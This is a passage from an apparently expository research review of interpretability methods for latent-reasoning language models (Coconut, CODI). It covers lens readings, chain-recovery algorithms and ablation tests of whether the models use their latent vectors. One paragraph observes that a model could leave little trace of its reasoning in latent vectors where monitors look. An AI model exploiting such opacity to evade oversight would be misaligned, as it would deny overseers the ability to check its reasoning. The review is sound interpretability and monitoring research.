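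The improvements may be due to chance. Six latent steps give 15 pairs, and the blogger tried each with several strengths and both signs. With that many attempts, some edits would probably beat the unedited model even if none had a real effect. Choosing the best edits on one set of problems and measuring them on another would be a convincing test.

An edit to the cache affects the answer immediately, whereas an edit to a latent vector has to pass through another step first. In the fourth post, the blogger ran an extra latent step after editing the cache, and the advantage of editing the cache disappeared. This suggests that the advantage came from the more direct route to the answer, not from better directions in the cache.

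The fourth post also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The logit lens decoded the first direction as the end-of-reasoning marker at every latent position. The first two directions together separated the odd steps from the even ones. So the largest differences between latent vectors seem to reflect the model's progress through its latent steps and have little to do with the numbers in the problem.

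The keys and values showed no such structure. Their directions had similar amounts of variation and no clear interpretation, and the steps didn't form separate groups. The answer depends on the cache, but a lens doesn't show which parts of the residual stream end up in the cached keys and values, so a lens reading of a latent vector can miss what matters most for the answer.

### What would settle the question

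A better test would first record the model's own answer to every problem. The problems it gets wrong are the most informative, because its answer differs from the correct one. If a tuned lens shows the model's wrong answer more often than the correct answer on these problems, it is probably detecting a real sign of the model's output. For the team problem, reporting whether the model answered 10 or 24 would have removed most of the confusion.

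The number-chain task in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* would suit this well. Every running value is known in advance and lies between 0 and 49, so it is easy to calculate how often a lens would be right by chance. The models also make many mistakes on long chains.

The translators would need far more data. At six latent vectors per problem, the GSM8k-Aug training problems would give about 2.3 million. One lens should be trained on these vectors and another on the same number of text positions, so that the amount of data can't explain a difference between them. Both should be scored on new problems by how well they match the last layer. A third lens with only the learned constants would show which readings appear regardless of what the latent vector contains.

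The lens readings would then need a causal test. Suppose a tuned lens shows the number 24 at the sixth vector and the logit lens doesn't. The experimenter could replace that vector, along with its cached keys and values, with one that reads as 30, while leaving the third and fifth vectors alone. If the answer changes to 30 much more often than with a random replacement, the tuned lens shows something that the model uses and the logit lens doesn't show. If the answer stays at 24, the number at the sixth vector is at most a copy that the model doesn't need for its answer.

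It would also help to use a model that depends on its latent steps. The 8-billion-parameter model from cds-jb solves nearly as many GSM8k problems without its latent vectors as with them, so even a correct reading of those vectors might reveal little about how it gets most of its answers. A model of the same size, described in *Qwen3-8B · CODI multi-hop recall*, may be a better choice. It recalls chains of facts, and its documentation includes tests that remove the latent vectors, shuffle them or replace them with vectors from another problem. These tests would show which problems the model can't solve without its latent steps, and the lens comparison could then use only those problems.

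## Can a whole chain of reasoning be recovered from the readings?

A whole chain of reasoning can usually be recovered on short arithmetic problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched four small models for complete correct solutions and found them in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. But they counted numbers from the question as part of the chain, so on many problems they had to find only one number in the latent vectors. Finding a chain doesn't show that the model used it.

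Dilgren and Wiegreffe's April 2026 paper describes two algorithms for turning the logit lens's top ten tokens at each latent position into a chain of reasoning. Backtracking looks for a solution the researcher already knows, while forward chaining proposes a solution and tests it. They ran both on four models, the Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. They used only GSM8k problems because the models almost always gave the same answers to the logic puzzles without any latent steps.

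### Working backwards from the answer

The solution to Carmen's puzzle problem is 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. Backtracking treats this as a tree, with 70 at the top, 30 and 40 below it, and the four numbers from the question at the bottom.

These are the readings from the Coconut model based on GPT-2 small:

| Latent vector | Top token | Other numbers among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer marker | 3, 10, 15, 30 |
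| 2 | 30 | 3, 20, 33, 300, 3000 |
| 3 | end-of-text marker | 75 |
| 4 | answer marker | 5, 7, 8, 20, 25, 80 |
| 5 | 40 | 4, 20, 35, 41, 44, 50 |
| 6 | answer marker | 30, 80, 302, 332 |
| 7 | 70 | 7, 50, 74, 82, 90, 370, 670, 770 |

The search works down the tree, and each number has to appear at an earlier position than the result it helps to produce:

1. The model's answer is 70, so the search needs 30 and 40.
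2. It finds 40 at the fifth vector and 30 at the second.
3. To get 40 it needs 5 and 8 before the fifth vector, and finds both at the fourth.
4. To get 30 it needs 10 and 3 before the second vector, and finds both at the first.

Every number is in place, so the chain counts as found. The search is called backtracking because, when a choice leads to a dead end, it goes back and tries another position with the same number.

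If the model's answer is wrong, the search starts from the correct answer instead, if that is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. If the correct answer is not in the top ten, the search fails immediately.

Many problems have more than one valid solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe added alternative solutions from another dataset, which gave a median of five per problem. They also removed test problems whose written solution was missing or didn't end in the correct answer. This left 1,194 of the 1,319 test problems.

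### How many chains the search found

The results for the two GPT-2 models show how much depends on what counts as part of a chain:

| Chain searched for | Coconut, right answers | CODI, right answers | Coconut, wrong answers | CODI, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solution, latent vectors only | 54% | 5% | 19% | 2% |
| Any known solution, latent vectors only | 65% | 8% | 24% | 4% |
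| Original solution, question numbers allowed | 85% | 61% | 29% | 19% |
| Any known solution, question numbers allowed | 93% | 71% | 36% | 24% |
| Best of five random chains, question numbers allowed | 7% | 2% | 8% | 2% |

The search gave similar results for the Llama models and CODI on GPT-2. Across the three models, it found a known solution for 65% to 71% of the correctly answered problems when it could use numbers from the question, but for only 8% to 17% when it couldn't.

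Allowing question numbers is reasonable because a model can attend to the 10 and the 3 in the question whenever it needs them, without copying them into a latent vector. CODI apparently doesn't copy them, at least not in a form that the lens shows.

But it also makes the search much easier. In a two-step problem, the second step normally uses the result of the first, so that result is the only number the latent vectors have to contain. In a one-step problem, they don't have to contain any numbers. Problems with one or two steps make up about half of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly and 46% of those that CODI answered correctly. For these problems, a "complete chain" means at most one decoded number.

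Longer problems are a better test of whether a whole chain can be recovered. When the search could use numbers from the question, it found a solution for 95% of the three-step problems Coconut answered correctly and 79% of the four-step ones. For CODI, the rates were 73% and 50%. The low five-step rates reported in an earlier section, 38% and 20%, come from only 13 and 20 problems.

### What the random chains rule out

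Seven latent positions with ten tokens each give the search up to 70 tokens to choose from, so it might find almost any chain by chance. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions taken from other problems with the same number of steps. Even with five of these random chains per problem, the search found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. Five is a fair number because a typical problem also has five known solutions.

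This shows that the lists aren't so long that just any chain could be found in them. It is a weaker test of whether the search would find wrong chains that use the problem's own numbers, because a solution to some other problem mostly contains numbers unrelated to the problem about Carmen. The search also has to find the chain's final answer at the answer position, which probably eliminates most random chains at the start.

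A harder comparison would use plausible mistakes. Someone who mixed up the numbers in Carmen's problem might calculate 10×8=80, 5×3=15 and 80+15=95. The table of readings has 80 at the fourth vector and 15 at the first, and the other operands are in the question. Only the final answer is missing, since 95 is not in the top ten at the answer position. A search that accepted only top-ranked tokens would keep 30 and 40 and reject 80 and 15.

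The random chains also can't show whether the model uses the numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

### Correct chains behind wrong answers

One problem shows how a correct chain can appear in the readings even when the model's answer is wrong. Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and then has $100, and the problem asks how much she had at the start. The solution is 5×8=40 and 100−40=60, but Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140.

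The model's latent vectors show 5 and 8, then 40, then 100, then 140. Backtracking counts the correct solution, 5×8=40 and 100−40=60, as found because 60 ranks sixth at the answer position. But the readings fit 5×8=40 and 100+40=140 better, and the model answered 140. The two chains differ only in the last operation and its result, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe left operations out of the search because the lens rarely shows them.

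The wrong chain is arguably more useful here because it suggests that the model went wrong by adding the allowance instead of subtracting it.

The method also partly explains the lower success rate on wrong answers. For Coconut on GPT-2, the correct answer was among the top ten tokens in only 46.5% of the wrongly answered problems, so the search failed on the rest before it reached the latent vectors. If it succeeded on 36% of all wrongly answered problems, it succeeded on about 77% of those where it could start, which is much closer to the 93% for right answers. The same calculation for CODI gives about 48%, compared with 71% for right answers.

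Wrong answers are probably also more common on longer problems, where the search does worse even when the model is right.

### Proposing a chain and testing it

Backtracking is of little use to someone who doesn't know the solution. Forward chaining starts from the readings instead:

1. **Propose.** At each latent vector, the algorithm takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then lists every way to get this result by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three available numbers. These can come from the question, from earlier results or from the top tokens at an earlier vector (one position back for Coconut, two for CODI).
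2. **Test.** It changes a number in the question that the proposed step depends on and runs the model again. The step passes if the top number at the same position changes to the newly predicted result. Each step gets three such tests, and if it fails, the algorithm tries the next proposal.
3. **Assemble.** It starts from the step that gives the model's answer and works back through the steps that supplied its numbers. The chain counts as verified if every step in it does.

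Dilgren and Wiegreffe demonstrate this on CODI with Llama 3.2 1B, using a question in which Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has won 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. (The 23-medal version in an earlier section is one of the altered questions.) The solution is 22−5=17, 22+17=39 and 39×10=390.

The top number at the third vector is 17, which could come from 22−5 or from 5+22−10. If Ali has 21 medals instead of 22, both formulas predict 16, and the top number does change to 16. Changing the 5 or the 10 can tell the formulas apart, because they then predict different numbers. Over three tests, 22−5 passed every time and 5+22−10 passed once. If one pass were enough, the algorithm could have accepted the wrong formula, although it favours formulas with fewer numbers.

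The next step, 22+17=39, passed all three tests at the fifth vector. The last step, 39×10=390, happens at the answer position and passed two of the three. The recovered chain therefore matches the written solution, and it counts as verified unless every step must pass all three tests.

As in the version with 23 medals, the total (here 39) is already the top number at the second vector, before Izzy's number appears. The algorithm could not make 39 from the numbers available there, so it left that reading out. If the model worked out 39 while reading the question and only copied it to the fifth vector, the copy would also pass the tests, because it would change exactly as predicted.

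### What verification adds

For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining found a verified chain for 93% of correctly answered problems when each step needed one pass out of three. The rate was 84% with two passes and 67% with three. Results for the two CODI models differed by at most 8 percentage points. Coconut did much worse on Llama than on GPT-2, by up to 49 points.

A verified step is better evidence than a backtracking match, because a number that ended up in the top ten by accident would rarely change to exactly the predicted value. A verified step shows that the number in the vector depends on the numbers in the question, but not that the answer depends on the number in the vector, because the test never changes the vector. Cywinski and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the vector by swapping vectors, but only on templated three-step problems.

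The tests also assume that the model solves the altered question the same way. If it rearranges the steps or makes a mistake, a correct proposal fails the test, which is why Dilgren and Wiegreffe report results for three levels of strictness. The assumption can fail badly on other tasks. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) edited logic problems so that the correct answer changed. A model with written reasoning changed its answer to match about 73% of the time, versus 17% for Coconut and 4% for CODI. On a task where the model barely responds to edits, forward chaining would verify very little.

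### Which problems qualify

Dilgren and Wiegreffe could use only 460 of the 1,319 test problems for forward chaining. Every number in the question and the written solution had to be different, because otherwise it would be unclear which one the algorithm should change. Each number also had to be a single token, since the lens can't show longer ones. The researchers needed the written solutions to choose these problems, even though the algorithm doesn't use the solutions.

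Each step must also depend on at least one number in the question, because the algorithm can't test a step that relies only on general knowledge, such as the number of hours in a week. The set of possible operations must be small, because the algorithm tries them all. In logic puzzles, many steps have the same result ("true" or "false"), so a reading of "true" wouldn't show which step produced it.

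Backtracking matches numbers more loosely, accepting the first nonzero whole-number token in place of a longer number, so a 5 can stand for 0.5. It still misses some chains that seem to be there. In one problem, 30% of 120 watermelons are ripe. The written solution uses 30/100, but only the 30 appears in the Coconut model's readings, so the search fails. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from failures like this one that their rates are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. The rates may not be a lower bound, because the search can also find a chain the model probably didn't follow, as in Bailey's problem.

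Neither algorithm extends easily to commonsense questions. Ferreira and colleagues point out that several lines of reasoning can plausibly support the same answer to such a question. There would be no fixed chain to search for, and no arithmetic rule for predicting how a reading should change.

### A readable chain as a sign of a correct answer

Forward chaining found verified chains less often when the model's answer was wrong. For Coconut on GPT-2, the gap reached 62 percentage points. Finding a verified chain could therefore help someone decide whether to trust an answer, even without proof that the model followed that chain.

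Suppose the algorithm verifies chains for 84% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, and that a third of the answers are right, which is roughly Coconut's accuracy. Out of 300 problems, it would verify chains for 84 of the 100 right answers and 44 of the 200 wrong ones. About 66% of the answers with a verified chain would then be right, compared with about 9% of those without one. In this example, a missing chain is a more reliable sign that an answer is wrong than a verified chain is that it's right.

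This can be reconciled with the finding by Cywinski and colleagues that correct intermediate values remain readable when the answer is wrong, because a verified chain has to end in the answer the model gave. If the model gets 8 and 16 right in the team problem and then answers 22, both values are readable, but no sensible last step connects them to 22. Some of the signal may therefore come from the answer itself and not from the latent vectors.

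Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps on some problems and is then more likely to miscalculate. The gap could also arise because harder problems cause both wrong answers and missing numbers. Comparing right and wrong answers to problems of the same length would help separate these explanations. Another useful check would be whether chains predict correctness better than the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which is available without extra runs.

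### Are these models largely interpretable?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude in their abstract that current latent reasoning models "largely encode interpretable processes". In their discussion of forward chaining, they call the models "moderately interpretable", which fits the evidence better. The searches often find the numbers from a textbook solution, but to interpret the process we would also need to know how the model combines these numbers and whether its answer depends on them.

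The Coconut model on Llama gives reason for caution, because a search can find complete chains in it even though it hardly needs its latent vectors. Backtracking found a known solution for at least 65% of its right answers. Yet when Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each of its latent vectors with an average over many problems, accuracy fell by only 5.8 percentage points, compared with 25 to 31.5 points for the other three models. This low reliance on latent vectors may also be why forward chaining did so much worse on this model than on the GPT-2 version. The Llama model's accuracy was also about 10 points below the published figure, so the difference between the two versions may have more to do with how well the Llama model was trained than with its size.

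The decoded chain can even reach the right answer when the model gets it wrong. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to generate compressed versions of written solutions, and a separate decoder to turn them back into text. In one version, the decoded text reached the right answer on 61.3% of GSM8k problems, but the model itself did so on only 50.7%. The text was therefore right and the model wrong on at least one problem in ten. The decoder writes the solution out step by step and can repair small errors along the way, so its text may be better than the reasoning it is meant to represent.

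*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more positive. It concludes that latent vectors contain compressed but faithful versions of reasoning steps, and that the early vectors have the most influence. It also reports that adjusting the vectors to fit the patterns it identified made models more accurate without retraining. This result comes closer to the kind of evidence the chain searches lack, because it involves changing the vectors and measuring the effect.

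Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main caveat is that Coconut and CODI may be readable only because they learn from written solutions. The search methods also rely on the models solving problems the way those solutions do. Backtracking can detect only solutions that someone has written down, and forward chaining can detect only short formulas with ordinary arithmetic. If a model had learned some other way to solve the problem, neither method would find a chain.

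## Do the models need the latent steps that are being read?

On logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI give almost the same answers with or without their latent steps. On arithmetic the steps help, but estimates of their effect on the same kind of model range from a gain of about 25 percentage points to a small loss. Most of these tests use models with about a billion parameters or fewer. In one test on larger models, removing every latent vector changed only about one answer in ten.

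If a model would give the same answer without its latent vectors, reading them with a lens does little to explain that answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore recommend checking that a model needs its latent vectors on a task before studying how it uses them.

### A comparison that favoured CODI

Shen and colleagues, who introduced CODI, used it to train a Llama model that solved 55.6% of GSM8k problems. A separate Llama model that they trained to answer directly solved 30.9%. The 24.7-point difference looks like the benefit of latent reasoning.

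But CODI was also trained on written solutions, while the direct-answer model was trained only on questions and answers. As Cywinski and colleagues point out, the written solutions could have made CODI better at arithmetic even if its latent vectors contribute nothing.

Shen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 version of CODI with a separate, fixed teacher, so the student never learned to write solutions. It scored 27.1%, compared with 43.7% for ordinary CODI. When the student also learned to write solutions, it scored 42.2%. All three versions had latent steps, so the steps alone can't account for most of CODI's advantage.

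Some latent models also trained for longer. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 arithmetic experiments, Coconut trained for 50 passes over the data and CODI for 40, compared with 25 for the models that answered directly or wrote out their reasoning.

### One model with three ways to answer

Cywinski and colleagues removed this confound by training a single model to answer in three modes. In direct mode, the closing marker immediately follows the question, and the model answers. In written mode, the model writes its steps between an opening and a closing marker. In latent mode, six latent steps replace the written ones. All three modes use the same weights, so a difference between them can't come from one model having seen better training data.

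They trained this Llama 3.2 1B model for ten passes on GSM8k and CommonsenseQA, then also tested it on two other sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and SVAMP:

| Mode | GSM8k | CommonsenseQA | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 36.72% | 67.19% | 67.78% | 45.77% |
| Written | 42.10% | 64.78% | 80.37% | 48.50% |
| Latent | 41.60% | 66.94% | 83.33% | 48.50% |
| Latent minus direct (points) | +4.88 | −0.25 | +15.55 | +2.73 |

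The latent steps add 4.88 points on GSM8k, about a fifth of the original 24.7. They add much more on MultiArith and nothing on CommonsenseQA. Writing out the steps doesn't help on CommonsenseQA either, so the task may not benefit from intermediate steps of any kind.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained their own three-mode models, one for each combination of method, base model and dataset. The table compares these models' GSM8k results with those of separate models they trained for each way of answering.

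| Latent method and base model | Separate models: direct | Separate models: latent | Three-mode model: direct | Three-mode model: latent | Three-mode model: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 small | 16.8% | 33.1% | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 35.7% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI on GPT-2 small | 16.8% | 42.2% | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| CODI on Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 56.0% | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

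With separate models, latent reasoning wins in every row. In the three-mode models, it keeps a clear advantage only for CODI on GPT-2, and CODI on Llama does 2.4 points worse with its latent steps than without them.

The logic puzzles give a clearer result. On ProsQA, a GPT-2 model trained only to answer directly scored 76.0%, and Coconut scored 98.0%. In the three-mode model, the direct and Coconut modes both scored 94.2%. Coconut matched direct answering on both puzzle sets and with both base models, and CODI came within 0.4 points of direct answering. On ProsQA, the direct mode scored almost as high as the separately trained Coconut model, so most of Coconut's apparent advantage there comes from training.

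PrOntoQA may not require logical reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a model can solve every problem in it with a simple rule, which is to follow the category with the most branches of its own whenever the path branches. In one problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Two facts place vumpuses in other categories and only one does so for lorpuses, so the rule picks vumpus, which is correct. A model could learn this rule by counting how often each name appears.

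### Why the estimates differ

For CODI on Llama, the three estimates are a gain of 24.7 points, a gain of 4.88 and a loss of 2.4. The loss could be chance, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two three-mode studies, because their direct modes score almost the same (36.7% and 36.1%) while their latent modes score 41.6% and 33.7%.

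Cywinski and colleagues mixed commonsense questions into the training data, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained on arithmetic alone. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also kept the version of the model with the best balance of accuracy across the three modes, which may not be the version that performs best in latent mode. Either choice could matter, as could ordinary variation between training runs, but neither study tested these explanations.

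The much larger gap between the three-mode results and the original 24.7-point advantage comes mostly from worse latent reasoning. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Llama experiments, the latent mode scored 22.3 points lower than the separate CODI model. The rest of the gap comes from the direct mode, which scored 6.0 points higher than the separate direct-answer model, as one would expect if the written solutions help.

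The comparison controls for training data, but a three-mode model may rely less on its latent steps than an ordinary CODI model does. The three-mode model's direct and latent modes learn to give the same answers to the same questions, so training may favour a shared route that bypasses the latent vectors.

One way around this is to remove the latent steps from an ordinary CODI model. When Aswal and colleagues did so with the GPT-2 version, its accuracy fell from 41.8% to 25.6%, still well above the 16.8% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe's direct-answer model scored. This suggests that the latent steps and the extra training both contribute to CODI's accuracy. The comparison shows only roughly how much each contributes, because ordinary CODI never learns to answer without latent steps.

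### How early the answer settles

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also measured how many latent steps their separately trained models need. They inserted the closing marker after anywhere from zero to five latent steps and compared each answer with the one the model gives after all six. They defined two measures:

- The *first match* is the smallest number of steps at which the model gives its eventual answer.
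- The *stable match* is the smallest number after which the answer no longer changes.

Suppose a model answers the team problem with 16, 20, 24, 22, 24, 24 and 24 after zero to six steps. Its first match is at two steps, a third of the total, and its stable match is at four, or two thirds. Both measures compare each answer with the model's own final answer, whether or not that is correct.

The table gives the average first match and stable match as percentages of the full reasoning. For written reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed whole steps.

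| Task and base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug, GPT-2 small | 98.1 / 99.3 | 54.4 / 69.0 | 44.2 / 53.6 |
| GSM8k-Aug, Llama 3.2 1B | 89.3 / 90.6 | 19.5 / 22.5 | 30.9 / 37.7 |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 small | 92.0 / 97.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 4.0 |
| ProsQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.1 / 74.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 small | 45.5 / 47.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
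| PrOntoQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 54.6 / 54.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models almost always already give their final answer before taking any latent steps. Guessing can't explain this, because a random guess between two options would match that answer only half the time. On arithmetic, the latent models need between about a fifth and two thirds of their steps, while models that reason in writing need nearly all of their text.

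The arithmetic averages hide large differences between problems, with standard deviations of 30 to 36 percentage points. CODI on GPT-2 reaches its final answer after an average of 2.7 latent steps, but it needs none on many problems and most of them on others. A lens reading averaged over all problems mixes these cases.

Training with more latent steps doesn't seem to help Coconut either. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports the same arithmetic accuracy, 32.65%, with six latent steps and with 21. For step counts in between, accuracy ranged from 31.29% to 33.48%.

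### Dependence can fall as accuracy rises

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* measured this dependence at each stage of training by replacing all the latent vectors with random noise of the same length and counting how many answers changed. For Coconut on ProsQA, the answers depended less on the latent vectors as training went on, even as the model got better at the puzzles. In the Llama version, the share of answers that changed fell from 4.75% to zero.

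They then trained Coconut on two versions of GSM8k. One gave a choice between the correct answer and a wrong one, and the other asked for a number as usual. During training, Coconut's dependence on the latent vectors fell on the two-choice version and rose on the ordinary one. So the weak dependence on ProsQA may be due as much to the two-choice format as to the logic. Coconut beat written reasoning only on the two-choice version, where its dependence on the latent vectors fell.

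The result can depend heavily on what replaces the latent vectors. In a Llama-based CODI model trained on ProsQA, replacing them with noise changed 1.4% of answers, replacing them with their averages changed 0.4%, and replacing them with zeros changed 36.9%. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model produces, so it can disrupt later computation even if the model didn't need the original contents.

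Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found the same pattern in a much larger model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained to play chess with latent reasoning. The share of its moves that were legal rose from 48% before reinforcement learning to 61% after it. At both stages, replacing the latent vectors with one fixed vector or adding noise to them made no detectable difference, and removing them did mild damage. Replacing them with zeros reduced legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning improved this model mainly by shaping its weights during training.

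This means the flip rates in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* may overstate how much the models depend on their latent steps, because the paper replaces one latent vector at a time with zeros. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this often changed 10% to 20% of answers on GSM8k, but mostly less than 10% on CommonsenseQA. The difference between the tasks is still informative because both got the same treatment, and it agrees with the three-mode results.

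### Do latent vectors encode reasoning in 8-billion-parameter models?

Shuochen Chang, Tong Bai and colleagues reach the more positive conclusion that latent vectors faithfully encode reasoning steps in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (June 2026). They trained three base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Coconut and CODI. Their evidence comes from comparing the latent vectors with written reasoning steps and from changing the vectors.

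For the comparison, they averaged the latent vectors that roughly correspond to a written step and took the last-layer vector from the end of that step. They measured the similarity of the two sets with centered kernel alignment:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z, C) = \frac{\|Z^\top C\|_F^2}{\|Z^\top Z\|_F\,\|C^\top C\|_F}$$

Each row of $Z$ is an averaged latent vector, and each row of $C$ is the matching written-step vector, with the mean subtracted from each set. The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when examples that are close together in one set are also close together in the other.

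Chang and colleagues describe the alignment as strong but give no baseline. They computed it on batches of 64 steps, while vectors in the 8-billion-parameter models have 4,096 dimensions. With so few examples in so many dimensions, even two sets of unrelated random vectors can score close to 1. Scores for mismatched steps would show how much of the alignment would appear even between unrelated steps.

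They also trained a linear map to turn latent vectors into written-step vectors. This raised the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction, by 0.61 over the unchanged latent vectors. The gain shows a regular relationship between the two sets, but part of it may come from features that all written steps share. A stricter baseline would be a map that always returns the average written step.

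The lexical probe is the logit lens applied to the averaged latent vectors. Its top token matched the written step with an accuracy of 0.38. This is far above random guessing over the whole vocabulary, but that baseline is easy to beat because arithmetic solutions reuse many of the same small numbers and symbols.

The interventions address whether the model needs the vectors:

| Intervention | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
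|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early vector towards one from a similar problem | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Adjust an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Transplant all latent vectors from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

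Removing the latent vectors changes only 10.7% of answers. Chang and colleagues call the early vectors "causal hubs" because fewer answers change as the model keeps more vectors, but the number of changes has to fall to zero once the model keeps them all. Keeping the first vector lowers the share of changed answers by only 2 percentage points, which is weak evidence that this vector is especially important.

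The targeted edits have a larger effect, but they use information about the answer. The rotation moves the vector toward the last latent vector of the most similar training problem. The other edit makes the small change that would most increase the probability of the correct answer. Both show that an early vector can influence the output, but not that the model had stored a reasoning step there, since a calculated change can also exploit directions that the model doesn't normally use. A random edit of the same size would be a useful control.

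The transplants are the hardest result to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' claim. If the latent vectors held the reasoning the model follows, replacing them with another problem's vectors should often lead to a wrong answer, as replacing written reasoning does. The transplants changed only 2.5% of answers, fewer than removing the vectors did. Chang and colleagues still see evidence of "plan transfer", because 48.3% of the latent transplants count as moving the output in the donor problem's direction, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But 48.3% is about what chance would give if a transplant can move the output either towards or away from the donor's answer.

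In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in four Coconut models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They swapped reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the Llama 3 8B model, the swap barely changed accuracy with latent reasoning, from 60.9% to 61.0%, but reduced accuracy with written reasoning from 62.8% to 43.4%. However, they had trained the models' latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, where smaller models don't need it, so the models may never have learned to use latent vectors on exam questions.

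Chang and colleagues report that editing the vectors improved accuracy in all 90 arithmetic comparisons, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. For Coconut on Qwen3-8B, the accuracies listed for tuning the edits, including the baseline, are identical to the reported GSM8k test accuracies, so the edits may have been tuned on the test problems. The other models used the same settings without further tuning, so their gains are better evidence that the vectors can influence the answer. However, these gains are too small to show that the vectors hold most of the reasoning.

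The evidence supports a narrower claim than the published one. It indicates that latent vectors in these models resemble written steps in some respects and can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the models usually get their answers from them.

### Why a vector that the model can do without may still be in use

A model may use a latent vector even if its answer stays the same when the vector is removed. The model can also work directly from the question, and it may do so only when the latent steps are missing. Aswal and colleagues argue that removing the vectors shows only what the model can do without them.

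Counting changed answers can also miss a real but small influence. If a model gives one option a much higher probability than the other, a latent vector can contribute to that gap without determining the answer. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* therefore also measured how far noise in the latent vectors reduced the difference in log-probability between the model's original answer and the alternative. For one group of edited ProsQA problems, the median reduction was 1.71 midway through training and 0.20 near the end. A reduction of 0.20 lowers the odds in favour of the original answer by about 18%, a real effect that would rarely change the answer.

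A better test leaves the latent steps in place and changes what they contain. Cywinski and colleagues did this by swapping values, which produced some of the predicted new answers even though the same kind of model can solve many problems without latent steps. This is evidence that the model uses the latent steps, but not that it needs them. The distinction matters for monitoring because a model that can also work directly from the question could leave little trace of its reasoning in the latent vectors on exactly the problems where someone wants to check it.

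## Do the same readings appear in models without latent reasoning?

Many of the same readings do appear in models without latent reasoning. Aswal and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model that never feeds its vectors back in as input. On logic puzzles, it showed the same apparent search as Coconut, and on arithmetic, intermediate values could be read from its vectors more often than from CODI's. Finding such readings in a latent reasoning model therefore doesn't show that latent reasoning produced them. The best evidence of a real search comes from small models trained from scratch on logic puzzles.

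### Does Coconut follow several paths at once?

Breadth-first search checks everything in a network that is one link from the start, then everything two links away, and so on until it reaches the target. Hao and colleagues suggest that Coconut learned to do something like this on ProsQA. A written step has to name one category, whereas a latent vector could hold several possible next steps at once. Later papers often call this superposition.

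Their main example is a puzzle about Alex, in which four categories are one link away. Part of the network looks like this:

```
Alex → lempus
Alex → sterpus
Alex → zhorpus
Alex → grimpus → rorpus
```

To see how the model ranks the categories, Hao and colleagues interrupt its latent reasoning:

1. The model runs one or more latent steps.
2. The closing marker switches it back to text, and it continues with the next written step.
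3. For each category, they multiply the probabilities of the tokens that make up its name. If "lempus" split into two tokens with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60, for example, its probability would be 0.33.

After one latent step, lempus had the highest probability, 0.33. After two, rorpus had 0.87. The path to rorpus goes through grimpus, so the model can't have settled on lempus at the first step. Across the test set, the probability was spread over several categories after the first latent step and fewer after the second. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a search that starts broad and narrows.

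This method reads the text that the model would write next, not the latent vector itself. Any language model spreads probability over several words when the next word is uncertain, so the spread may reflect uncertainty about a single path. Staged training could also explain why the readings move one level deeper with each latent step. When one latent vector replaces "Alex is a grimpus", the model learns to produce the remaining text, which begins "Every grimpus". With two latent vectors, the remaining text begins "Every rorpus".

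Dilgren and Wiegreffe object that the example doesn't show that Coconut needs the search. They expect Coconut would have given the same answer if Hao and colleagues had made it answer immediately, as it did in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping tests.

### Models that lack the suspected cause

Aswal and colleagues tested these explanations with matched controls. They compared Coconut and CODI with four other models, first on GPT-2 small and then on Llama 3.2 1B:

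- The *pause-token model* has the same extra positions as Coconut and trains in the same stages. The input at each extra position is a learned vector that is the same for every problem, so nothing from the last layer returns to the first.
- The *mixed-stage Coconut* keeps the feedback but disturbs the order of training. At each update, it has a 30% chance of training on a stage other than the current one.
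- The *written-reasoning model* learned only from written solutions.
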